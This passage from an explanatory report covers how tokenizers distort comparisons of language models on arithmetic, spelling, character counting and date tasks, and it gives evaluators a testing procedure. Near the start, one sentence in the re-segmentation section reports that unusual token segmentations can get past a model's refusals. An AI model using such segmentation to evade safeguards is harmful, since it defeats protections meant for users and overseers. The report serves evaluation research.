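A gain therefore likely underestimates the benefit of the new token boundaries. If Llama improved by 33.7 points on arithmetic even though unfamiliarity hurt its performance somewhat, the boundaries themselves helped by more than that. A loss is ambiguous, because a model might do worse when it receives digits one at a time even though a model trained on single digits would have done better. Re-segmentation can show that a tokenizer is masking an ability, but not that a tokenizer is harmless or what the model would have learned with a different one.

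Random segmentation also lowers some models' scores more than others'. On GSM8K, it lowered Qwen 2.5's score by 6 points and OLMo 2's by 23. If an evaluator re-segmented the test for both models to make the comparison fairer, the gap between them would widen from 13 points to 30, and the extra 17 points would not reflect mathematical ability.

A good control is an equally unfamiliar segmentation with boundaries in unhelpful places. For the number above, 84|920|799|13 would work, since it also has four tokens. If grouping from the right raises the score and this segmentation doesn't, the improvement comes from the position of the boundaries rather than novelty or length.

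Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that the drop in performance also varies by language. They repeated the random and single-character tests in 27 languages on six tasks. With random segmentation, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its canonical score, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. With single characters the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, so Gemma was the most robust to random segmentation and Qwen was the most robust to single characters. Scores fell more in languages that a tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Larger models did a little better. On a multilingual reading test, the loss was 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

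Most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length, so longer sequences are not the main cause. They left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, leaving few alternative segmentations. The averages therefore omit some of the languages that tokenizers handle worst.

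Brief fine-tuning on varied segmentations can improve a model's accuracy without making it handle unfamiliar segmentations as well as the usual one. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, each in up to thirty segmentations. In the most successful version, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical segmentation and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random segmentations. The relative loss from random segmentation hardly changed, going from 8.5% to 8.6%.

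Most commercial services don't let users choose a model's input tokens. Users can still force new token boundaries by adding spaces or commas, as researchers have done with long numbers in GPT models, but the added characters may affect the answer in other ways. Ghosh and Jyothi note that unusual segmentations can also get past a model's refusals. The score on a re-segmented test of a hazardous task may therefore reflect fewer refusals as well as ability.

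### Replacing a trained model's tokenizer

Giving a trained model a new tokenizer is an imperfect test of the tokenizer's effect. The model keeps most of what it learned, but it has no vectors for tokens that weren't in its old vocabulary. Researchers have to construct those vectors and a new output layer, which damages the model.

Replacing a model's tokenizer without further training lowers some benchmark scores much more than others. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on building Portuguese language models, gives scores for Alibaba's Qwen 3 base models before and after such a replacement. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score barely changed on Brazil's bar exam (45.8% to 44.3%) and fell about five points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, it fell from 50.8% to 26.1%. Applying the same correction to every score would therefore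 be wrong for nearly all of these benchmarks.

Further training can repair much of the loss caused by changing a model's tokenizer. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) describes switching Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2's tokenizer, then training the altered model to imitate the original. Because the two models have different vocabularies, the method compares their predictions byte by byte. The altered model came close to the original on MMLU and two other benchmarks but followed instructions less well. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) reports an even smaller loss from a less drastic change, adding more than 80,000 tokens to Gemma 3 12B for Ukrainian. After a few GPU hours of training, the model averaged 77.27 on multiple-choice-style tasks, down from 78.18 before the change, and 11.81 on writing tasks, down from 12.68.

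These methods are designed to preserve a model's abilities, and their success suggests that much of a model's general knowledge does not depend on particular token boundaries. They are much less useful for explaining a gap between two models. If Llama did worse at arithmetic with Qwen's tokenizer, the reason could be the new digit grouping, the reconstructed vectors or too little retraining, and if it did better, the retraining might have helped. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could create a control by discarding the vectors of Llama's own tokenizer, rebuilding them by the same method and retraining for the same time, then compare it with the model that received Qwen's tokenizer. Even then, the rest of the network would have done most of its learning with Llama's original tokens.

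### Correlations across existing models

The easiest approach is to measure the tokenizers of many released models and check whether the measurements correlate with benchmark scores. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured 24 models' tokenizers in 15 languages. For English, 22 of the models had scores on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks. The strongest correlation, between average tokens per word and scores on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, was −0.38, and it shrank to −0.26 after an adjustment for model size. None of the 77 correlations Chiu tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

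That result is weaker evidence of no effect than it may appear. With 22 models and such a strict threshold, only a correlation of about 0.67 or more would have counted as significant. The models also have at most 17 distinct tokenizers, because five are Qwen 2.5 models that share one and Phi-3-mini uses Llama 2's. English tokenizers are also too alike to reveal much, and in seven of the models the share of English words that stay whole ranged only from 64% to 73%. A controlled experiment by Lotz and colleagues is better evidence that effects on general English tests are small.

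Chiu compared seven models in eleven languages on a translated version of MMLU-Pro, using a statistical model that gives each language model its own baseline. Models scored higher in languages where their tokenizers kept a larger share of words whole, by about 5.7 points for each standard deviation increase in that share. The association remained after Chiu adjusted for the amount of training data, and it stayed significant whichever single language Chiu left out.

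Training data could still explain much of the link between tokenization and performance. Developers who collect a lot of French text usually train both the tokenizer and the model on it, so French words stay whole and the model knows French well. Chiu tried to control for this by using the Qwen 2.5 family, whose five sizes share a tokenizer and a data mixture. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the score rose by 34.9 points in English, where 64% of words are single tokens, and by 25.8 in Hindi, where 4% are. Across the eleven languages, the correlation between this gain and the share of single-token words was 0.91, or 0.78 after adjusting for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. But because the tokenizer is the same throughout, the comparison is between languages, and English and Hindi differ in much more than tokenization. Wikipedia is also a rough guide to what Alibaba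 trained on, and Chiu describes all of these findings as correlational.

Lopardo and colleagues looked for the same kind of link in 159 models from three suites, each built to study tokenizers, where training data could not confound the results. They compared the models' scores with 27 published measures of tokenizer quality and a new one of their own. Some measures predicted performance for one suite or one language, but none did so consistently across suites, tasks and languages, and combining them did not help. Meister had similar trouble predicting task scores. Scores on spelling and character-manipulation tasks were only weakly related to scores on everything else, so miscounting the letters in "strawberry" does not show that a model is weak in general.

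### Calculating how far a gap moves

The most practical calculation for two finished models compares the gap between them before and after a change in segmentation. In a hypothetical example, model A's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, and model B's makes every digit a token. The evaluator gives both models the same 200 addition problems twice, once with plain numbers and once with separators marking groups of three digits from the right.

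| Hypothetical scores | Plain numbers | Regrouped numbers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 96% | +18 |
| Model B | 92% | 93% | +1 |
| A minus B | −14 | +3 | +17 |

The gap moves by 17 points, from a 14-point lead for B to a 3-point lead for A. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It cancels out anything that helps both models equally, such as numbers that are easier to read.

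With 200 problems, and if the four scores were independent, the standard error of the 17-point change would be about 4. That gives a 95% interval from roughly 9 to 25, which excludes zero, so the change is real. A's 3-point lead has an interval from about −1.5 to 7.5, so the test does not establish that A is the better model on regrouped numbers. The scores are not independent, because both models answer the same problems. Resampling whole problems, with each problem's four results kept together, gives a more exact interval.

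A solved 96% of the same sums in another format, so its low score on plain numbers did not come mainly from an inability to add. The original result was therefore poor evidence that B is better at arithmetic in general. B's high starting score does not explain why it gained less from the change of format, since B gained 1 of a possible 8 points while A gained 18 of a possible 22.

The 17-point figure depends on B, the length of the numbers and the kind of sum, so it isn't a fixed effect of A's tokenizer. It could be zero on a test of three-digit addition. It also doesn't predict how A would perform if its developer retrained it with B's tokenizer, because retraining would also change what A learned. Even for this test, the cause is not fully settled. Separators add characters as well as moving token boundaries, and A may have seen more worked examples with separators in training. The evaluator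 could test these other explanations by putting the same number of separators in the wrong places. If A's score then stays near 78%, the grouping is the likely explanation, but if it rises to 90%, most of the gain came from something else.

The relevant figures depend on the claim. A company whose invoices contain plain numbers should expect 78% from A, unless it adds separators. A claim about whether A can add should be based on both scores and the change in the gap, and a danger assessment should start from 96%.

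## Comparing models on arithmetic

Arithmetic is the clearest case of a tokenizer changing a test score. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes can split the numbers in the question and the answer at different place values. How much this distorts a comparison depends on the numbers in the test, how much the models may write before answering, and whether they have a calculator.

### A sum that left grouping misaligns

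Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate the problem with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so the model receives 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 and has to write 118|315|36. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, forces grouping from the right. The addends then become 8|302|080 and 3|529|456, and the answer 11|831|536 (leaving out the commas, which are also tokens).

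| Position | Grouped from the right | Grouped from the left |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 8 and 3 give 11 | 830 and 352 give 118 |
| Second token | 302 and 529 give 831 | 208 and 945 give 315 |
| Third token | 080 and 456 give 536 | 0 and 6 give 36 |

Grouping digits from the right splits the problem into three small sums, with no carries between them in this example. Grouping from the left is much messier. The first pair of tokens adds up to 1182, but the first token of the answer holds only 118. The 2 moves into the second token and becomes a 3, because 208 + 945 = 1153 carries a 1. The rest of the second token is 15, the middle two digits of 1153, and the last digit of 1153 moves into the third token.

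This happens because the answer has eight digits and the addends have seven. In 2302080 + 3529456 = 5831536, all three numbers have seven digits, and left grouping gives 230|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 583|153|6. Each token of the answer is now the sum of the two tokens in the same position, plus any carry. Single-digit tokenizers avoid the problem because each token covers only one column.

### The experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

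Singh and Strouse tested OpenAI models from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but an evaluator could reuse most of their design. They wrote 90 random addition problems with addends of seven to nine digits, so that each addend took three tokens, and showed the model eight solved examples before each problem. GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of the problems when the numbers had no commas and 97.8% when they did. Adding commas raised GPT-4's score from 84.4% to 98.9%.

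Commas could help for reasons unrelated to grouping. People often write long numbers with commas, so the training data may contain more arithmetic in that format. Singh and Strouse tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same positions (8#302#080), and accuracy hardly changed. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more forward passes to compute the answer. To test this, they placed separators at the left-grouped boundaries (830,208,0), which produced the same number of tokens as the normal commas. In another version, they added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change brought scores close to those with right grouping. The misplaced separators often made scores worse, and the model sometimes added zeros as if to complete the last group. Zheng and colleagues provide further evidence that the boundaries matter. They raised Llama 3.1's score from 36.5%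 to 70.2% by regrouping digits without adding any characters.

Singh and Strouse then wrote 1,300 addition problems, controlling the lengths of the addends and answers. In 900 of them, the answer was as long as the longer addend, and GPT-3.5 made 56 errors when the numbers had no commas, an accuracy of about 94%. In the other 400, which they call length-mismatch problems, the answer was longer than both addends, and accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. When the numbers had commas, the model made 25 errors across all 1,300 problems.

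On length-mismatch problems, apart from a few invalid answers, GPT-3.5 always got the first three digits right, and whenever it failed, it got the fourth digit wrong. In the worked sum, left grouping moves the fourth digit from the first token into the second. The model seems to have been close to guessing this digit. When it was wrong, the correct token was among its five most likely choices about half the time, as expected if it were picking among the ten digits at random.

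A test's mix of problems can therefore make the tokenizer's effect look large or small. When two random numbers have the same length, their sum has more digits than either number about 60% of the time. When their lengths differ by one digit, this happens about 6% of the time. At GPT-3.5's error rates, the score would be roughly 42% on a test with only equal-length addends and about 89% on a test with only addends whose lengths differ by one digit.

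Misaligned columns are only part of the explanation. In 600 of the 900 problems where GPT-3.5 did well, the two addends had different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up. In 83020801 + 3529456, for example, the first tokens are 830 and 352, but 830 stands for 83.0 million and 352 for 3.52 million. Even if all 56 errors were in those 600 problems, accuracy on them would still be 91%. GPT-3.5 handled addends that were misaligned with each other but failed when the answer's token boundaries matched neither addend.

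When the examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite a problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The model could evidently convert between the two ways of grouping digits, but it didn't do so unless it wrote out the conversion.

The gap in accuracy between numbers written with and without commas was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and smaller still in GPT-4's June 2023 version, but it widened in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the tokenizer's effect and that Turbo was a smaller model. This is a guess, because OpenAI had not published the models' sizes.

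### Do output tokens set the task?

Baeumel and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which they call output supervision. They argue that the tokenizer determines what task a model learns, because training corrects the model once per output token. A random guess at a three-digit answer such as 578 has a one in a thousand chance of being right, whether the model writes it as one token or three. But a model that writes one digit per token gets credit for each correct digit, while a model that writes the whole number as one token gets no more credit for 579 than for 112.

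In the experiment with small networks described earlier, Baeumel and colleagues tested each combination of two ways of reading numbers and two ways of writing them. They wrote every number with its units digit first, so a network never needed a carry from a column it had not reached yet. These are the average accuracies of the five best versions of each kind of network.

| | Writes single digits | Writes whole numbers |
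|---|---|---|
| Reads single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Reads whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

In the table, only the combination of whole-number input and whole-number output does badly. Switching the output from single digits to whole numbers lowers the score by about one point for networks that read single digits and by 13 for those that read whole numbers. Switching the input in the same way lowers it by about one point when the output is single digits and by nearly 14 when it is whole numbers. Since the input also affects the score, one could make an equally good case for "input supervision" from this table alone.

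The case for the output side therefore depends on the learning curves mentioned earlier. Each kind of network had 180 training runs, and the table covers only the best results, so it shows what each kind can achieve under favourable settings but gives little evidence of how easily it does so.

A second version of the experiment supports the account better. Baeumel and colleagues used the normal digit order, in which the first digit of the answer may depend on carries from columns the network writes later. They compared the four best networks of each kind. Those that wrote single digits all reached 100%, whether they read the question as single digits or whole numbers. Those that wrote whole numbers averaged about 96% if they read single digits and 90% if they read whole numbers. Accuracy now divides the networks by how they write the answer, although how they read the question still makes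 some difference among those that write whole numbers.

The probing results also changed with the digit order. With the normal order, later digits became partly readable even in networks that wrote single digits, because the networks needed them to work out carries. In networks that read whole numbers and wrote single digits, the probes identified the second digit with 69% accuracy, compared with 12% when the units digit came first. Guessing would give 10%. So a model can learn to look ahead when the task requires it, even though training never directly rewards this.

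Baeumel and colleagues padded every number to three digits and excluded sums above 999, so no answer is longer than its addends and the misalignment that caused GPT-3.5 to fail never arises. Their experiment tests the size of the output token, whereas Singh and Strouse's tests where the boundaries fall. GPT-3.5 did poorly when it changed only the format of its answer, which suggests that how a model reads a problem still matters after training. This doesn't refute the output account, because changing the format in a prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training.

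Other experiments also link token size to what a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two tokenizers on six-digit addition. With three-digit tokens, the model learned an internal representation of numbers from which a probe could read whether a number was even or what its last digit was. With a single token for most six-digit numbers, it learned no such representation, perhaps because each of the several hundred thousand tokens appeared so rarely in training. In full-size models, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier study from Baeumel's group, found separate internal pathways for hundreds, tens and units in models that write several digits per token. According to Baeumel and colleagues, single-digit models have only one pathway. But those models differ in more than their tokenizers, so tokenization may not be the cause. Each model also uses the same tokenizer for input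 and output, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The small networks had about 3.4 million parameters and learned only three-digit addition, so the size of the effect in commercial models remains unknown. The explanation is a good reason to check a comparison for tokenizer effects, but it doesn't provide a way to correct for them.

Researchers seldom make that check. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 state how the models they test tokenize numbers, and 83 compare single-digit with multi-digit models without mentioning the difference. Another 20 use only one type, and the remaining six include models whose tokenizers are not public. Baeumel and colleagues claim only that readers of the 83 papers cannot tell whether tokenizers determined the results.

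The survey probably misses some mismatched comparisons because it sorts models into only two types, single-digit and multi-digit. GPT-2 and Llama 3 both count as multi-digit, although GPT-2 splits numbers by frequency and Llama 3 always groups up to three digits into a token. Models from the same developer can also tokenize numbers differently. Meta's Llama switched from single-digit to multi-digit tokens between versions 2 and 3, as did Microsoft's Phi between versions 3 and 4. DeepSeek-Math-7B uses single-digit tokens, but DeepSeek-R1 does not.

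### What remains in newer models

The best evidence on newer models comes from *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers. It tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits. The two numbers in each addition had the same length, and the prompt asked for just the answer. Every model without a calculator got worse as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

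GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the addends' length in digits was a multiple of three. At those lengths, its tokenizer splits each addend into three-digit tokens, with no shorter token at the end. This can't be quite the same problem that GPT-3.5 had. Sums of equal-length numbers gain a digit about 60% of the time at any length, so length mismatch alone doesn't explain why multiples of three are easier. Bie and colleagues suggest that columns are harder to line up when a number contains tokens of different sizes.

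Many of the wrong answers began like the sum that results from writing one addend too far to the left. Bie and colleagues required only the first six digits to match such a sum, because the models tended to make further errors in later digits. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which use single-digit tokens, most often shifted it by one. This match between shift and token length is hard to explain without the tokenizer.

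But the single-digit models made more of these errors overall. A 60-digit number takes 60 tokens in Gemini and 20 in GPT-5, so longer tokens may give a model fewer chances to lose its place. Singh and Strouse found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5, whose remaining errors were nearly all off by one in the last digit of a token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic. Together these results don't show that either design is better in general, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a single-digit model has the advantage.

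A lot of the errors have little to do with tokens. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were in carrying, in columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10, just below or just at the point where a carry is needed. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are like this. Bie and colleagues found that a simple formula often fits a model's accuracy. If the model fails on each such column with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails on 2% of these columns would solve about 74% of sums that contain 15 of them, and such sums typically have around 75 digits. Two models could therefore differ widely on long additions because of a tiny difference in how reliably they carry.

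Number formatting also affects accuracy, separately from how a tokenizer groups digits. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 on the same 336 calculations in plain digits and in six regional formats. Some models did as well or better with the American format (922,436.38) as with plain digits, while Gemini did consistently badly with every kind of formatted number. In a statistical model that adjusted for format, each additional token per digit was associated with about 40% lower odds of a correct answer. Swapping the comma and the full stop, as much of Europe does, was associated with about 90% lower odds than the American format, even though both group digits in threes. Adding an unfamiliar separator to fix a tokenizer's digit grouping can therefore reduce accuracy more than the grouping itself does.

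#### Longer reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning can do arithmetic one column at a time. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested three newer models on Number Cookbook, a benchmark that covers arithmetic, comparisons and conversions between number formats. It ran Gemini 3 at both its minimal and high reasoning settings.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
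| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

High reasoning raised Gemini's score on longer numbers by nearly 22 points and lowered it on shorter ones by 6, while using about 21 times as many tokens. It widened Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 on longer numbers from 23 points to 45, although neither model's tokenizer changed. The results also depend on the test. On NumericBench, which includes numbers embedded in ordinary text, GPT-5.4 had the highest arithmetic score of the three models.

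Ni attributes some of the differences between these models to their tokenizers, but the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Ni also argues that reasoning cannot change how a model receives its input. That is true of the original prompt, but GPT-3.5 overcame its poor digit grouping by copying the numbers out with commas, and a model that reasons at length has enough space to do the same.

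Long reasoning makes accuracy harder to measure because some responses run out of tokens before giving an answer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 added binary numbers with medium reasoning, this happened in 3% to 25% of responses, depending on the input format. Counting those responses as wrong lowered accuracy by as much as 58 points at some lengths.

Leaving out unfinished problems can also mislead. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of the open model Olmo 3 7B from 86.9% to 93.1% on sums of two to six digits. These figures cover only the 291 of 384 problems that the model finished both with and without reasoning, including just 63 of the 128 six-digit sums.

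#### Calculators

Letting a model run code removes most of the difficulty. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, and its accuracy stayed high at every length. It usually wrote a short Python script, and the remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying its result incorrectly.

Digit grouping still clearly affects arithmetic in 2025 models that answer directly, mainly on long numbers. When models can use a calculator, the effect is too small to matter for most comparisons. Long reasoning greatly reduced Gemini 3's errors on long numbers, but Ni didn't vary digit grouping, so it is unknown how much reasoning reduces the errors caused by the tokenizer. All of these models now have successors, so an evaluator should repeat the tests on current versions.

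### A procedure for arithmetic tests

1. **Report each model's digit grouping.** For an open model, run the tokenizer on numbers of the lengths in the test. For a closed model, Bie and colleagues added digits one at a time and watched the provider's token count. For Claude Opus 4.1 it rose by one for every three digits, and for Gemini 2.5 by one for every digit. A count can't show whether groups start from the left or the right, since both give the same total. Check each version separately: Singh and Strouse found that Claude 2.1 still split numbers by frequency.

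2. **Separate the problems by length.** Put sums whose answer is longer than both addends in one group and the rest in another, and publish a score for each. Include some addends whose length is a multiple of three and some whose length isn't. With 200 problems in a group, the standard error is at most 3.5 points. A short pilot helps to avoid tests that are far too easy or too hard. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that without written reasoning most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, while five-digit ones are beyond even leading models.

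3. **Run every problem in several number formats.** Use plain digits, normal commas, and separators in the wrong places as a control. Every format should contain the same problems. Dalton used different sums for each format, so those scores mix the effect of the format with the luck of the draw. Accept an answer in any of the formats and remove the separators before scoring. The scoring program that Bie and colleagues used removes commas but would mark "1 234" wrong, which was harmless in their test but would penalize a model for copying a format with spaces.

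4. **Test with and without tools.** Have each model answer directly, then with written reasoning, then with a calculator. Give the share of unfinished answers next to each score, and count them as wrong in one version of the result and leave them out in another. In the calculator runs, log whether the model called the tool and whether it copied the result correctly.

5. **Compare the gaps across conditions.** Calculate how far the gap between the models moves from plain digits to commas, as in the earlier example. If model A trails only on plain sums with longer answers, and catches up with normal commas but not with misplaced ones, digit grouping is the likely cause. If it trails in every format, look at its errors next. Shifts by a whole token still suggest the tokenizer, while errors spread over columns that add up to 9 or 10 suggest unreliable carrying. And if the gap closes once both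 models have a calculator, a buyer whose software provides one can ignore it.

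## Comparing models on spelling, dates and step-by-step reasoning

Counting the letters in a word is probably the best-known task that language models fail. People usually blame the tokenizer, though the evidence for this is weaker than it is for long sums. Tokens hide letters, but models still learn a good deal about spelling, and some of their errors seem to arise later, when they turn what they know into an answer. Models from 2026 score very differently depending on whether they spell the word out first.

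### How models learn letters they never receive

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into str|aw|berry, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). The model receives three vocabulary numbers, which don't show that the first token contains one r and the last contains two. To count the r's, the model must have learned how each token is spelled, and it must then add 1, 0 and 2. Google's byte-level ByT5 splits the word into ten tokens, one per letter, so each r arrives as the same token and the model only has to count.

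Capital letters, punctuation and a leading space change how GPT-4's tokenizer splits a word. Rabe and colleagues found 22 different tokens in a short list of variants of "strawberry", and the model has to learn the spelling of each separately.

A language model can learn which letters a token contains from indirect clues. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small models and checked whether a classifier could tell from a token's vector if the token contained a given letter. The classifier's accuracy was 66.7% on their main model and 84.0% on GPT-J, a larger open model, compared with 50% for guessing. They then replaced every letter in the training text with a random one, which should have left nothing to learn. Accuracy was still 58.2% with a BPE tokenizer but fell to 50.0% when each whole word was one token, so the tokenizer itself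 was providing information about spelling. BPE joins some pairs of letters before others, so token boundaries rarely separate certain pairs, and a token's neighbours therefore give clues about its letters.

English also provides clues to a token's spelling. Some letter sequences are much more common than others, tokens ending in "ed" tend to behave like past-tense verbs, and many words starting with "sl" relate to sliding. The models learned spelling unevenly, though. The classifier was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

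A model may know more about a token's spelling than the token's vector contains. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that models can spell out single tokens even though a linear classifier could not extract the letters from the tokens' vectors.

### CharBench: which words cause errors?

If tokens cause spelling errors, the way a tokenizer splits a word should help predict whether a model gets it right. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CharBench* with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters, sampled evenly by length from a large text collection. Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had to answer with only a number. Their average accuracy was 50.3%.

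| Task | Example | Average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi" (4) | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" (5) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | e in "cheese" (2) | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | n in "cinnamon" (7) | 32.4% | 63.1% |

When models counted how many times a letter appeared in a word, the number of tokens in the word hardly mattered. Its average correlation with correct answers was −0.05, compared with −0.21 for the length of the word and −0.31 for the number of times the letter appeared.

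Tokenization mattered more for finding a letter's position than for counting letters. GPT-4o did worse when the token containing the letter was longer. The correlations were −0.25 for first positions and −0.26 for last positions, the strongest of any property that Uzan and Pinter measured for that model. This makes sense because finding a position requires knowing the order of letters inside the token, while counting only requires knowing which letters are there. But correlations of this size account for only about 6% of the variation in right and wrong answers.

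Every word in CharBench reaches the model as tokens, so the benchmark can only compare different ways of splitting words. It can't show that tokens are harmless for counting. If tokens hid the letters and made all words equally hard, the correlation between how a word is split and counting accuracy would be zero.

Rabe and colleagues trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same text with the same tokenizer, but added information about spelling to one model's token vectors. That model counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, against 12.6% for the other, and named the letter at a given position correctly 16.2% of the time, against 10.3%. Missing information about spelling was therefore one obstacle, but not the only one, since the improved model still got most questions wrong and neither model could reverse any words.

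The choice of task also affects the ranking. GPT-4o-mini beat DeepSeek-V3 by 8 points at counting a letter but lost by about 12 to 15 points at finding a letter's position. A test with only counting questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from CharBench's overall score.

### SyntaxBench: grouping words by their tokens

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) give the tokenizer a much larger role. They tested eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks, such as recognizing palindromes and finding the longest string in a list. One task was to count the characters in a string. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token English words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%.

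This comparison can't separate the effect of token count from that of word length, because words with more tokens usually have more letters, and CharBench found that longer words are harder. It's also odd that one-token words did best. If the main problem were that tokens hide a word's letters, these words should be the hardest, since the model receives no smaller pieces of them. Perhaps models have memorized the lengths of common words.

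Larni and colleagues also ran a better test, comparing English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenizers split the random strings into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. After four worked examples and without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B gave the right length for 97% of random strings but only 79% of English words. Models presumably know English words far better, so this result is hard to explain by familiarity. However, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did better on English. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons across the six tasks showed a significant difference, and 23 of those favoured random strings.

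Larni and colleagues recommend that evaluators always report character-level results by token count. This is useful if they also group words by length, so that they compare nine-letter words that are two tokens long with nine-letter words that are four.

### Where models lose the count

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models 10,000 questions, with the correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

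Yet simple classifiers could often read the right count from the models' internal activity, even for words that were not in the classifiers' training data. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy exceeded 90% for single tokens in the early layers and 80% at the end of the word. It dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. When Datta and colleagues converted the activity at each layer into a provisional answer, the correct count lost probability in the last layers to the answer the model tends to give. They conclude that these models compute the count and then suppress it.

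The first half of that conclusion is slightly overstated, because a classifier can extract information that the model itself never uses. The second half rests on about 100 questions that the model got wrong, so a wrong answer had to overcome the correct one somewhere in the model. The study still gives good reason to doubt that a wrong count always means the model lacks the spelling. It also suggests another explanation for CharBench's main result. A model that answers 1 whenever it is unsure will make more errors as the true count rises, regardless of its tokenizer.

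### Dates

Dates combine the problems of spelling and arithmetic. For example, 27 October 1606 can be written without separators as 10271606. Llama 3 and GPT-4o split this into 102|716|06, cutting through the day and the year, while the open model OLMo splits it into 10|27|16|06. Tokenizers that treat each digit as a separate token, such as Qwen's, need eight tokens.

In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) measured how badly tokenizers break up dates. Their fragmentation ratio adds 0.10 if a token boundary cuts through the day, month or year, 0.10 if a separator is lost, 0.05 for each token beyond the ideal number, and up to 0.30 depending on how much the tokens differ from the ideal ones. Llama 3 splits 10271606 into three tokens, the ideal number, but the split cuts through parts of the date and shares no token with the ideal split, so it scores 0.40.

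Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy on date questions tended to be lower when tokenizers fragmented the dates more. The correlation was −0.61 on a set of 6,500 questions, such as what date falls 10,000 days before a given one. But old and future dates are also rarer in training text, and the models differed greatly in size, so fragmentation may not be the cause. There are also clear exceptions. Qwen's tokenizer fragmented dates more than Llama 3's, with an average ratio of 0.55 compared with 0.29, yet Qwen 2.5 7B scored 40.6% on date arithmetic and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5%.

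Changing the date format within one model gives better evidence. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2% on dates written with slashes and 61.2% on dates in the same day-month-year order without them. Slashes prevent tokens from running across the parts of a date, but they also make clear where each part ends, which would help regardless of the tokenizer.

Bhatia and colleagues also found signs that larger models need fewer layers to piece together dates that the tokenizer has split. For dates before 2010, a classifier could tell from layer 4 of Qwen 2.5 7B whether two differently written dates matched, but only from layer 12 of the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The pattern was less clear for dates from 2010 to 2025, where the classifier reached the 80% accuracy threshold only at layer 17 of the 7-billion-parameter model and never in the smallest.

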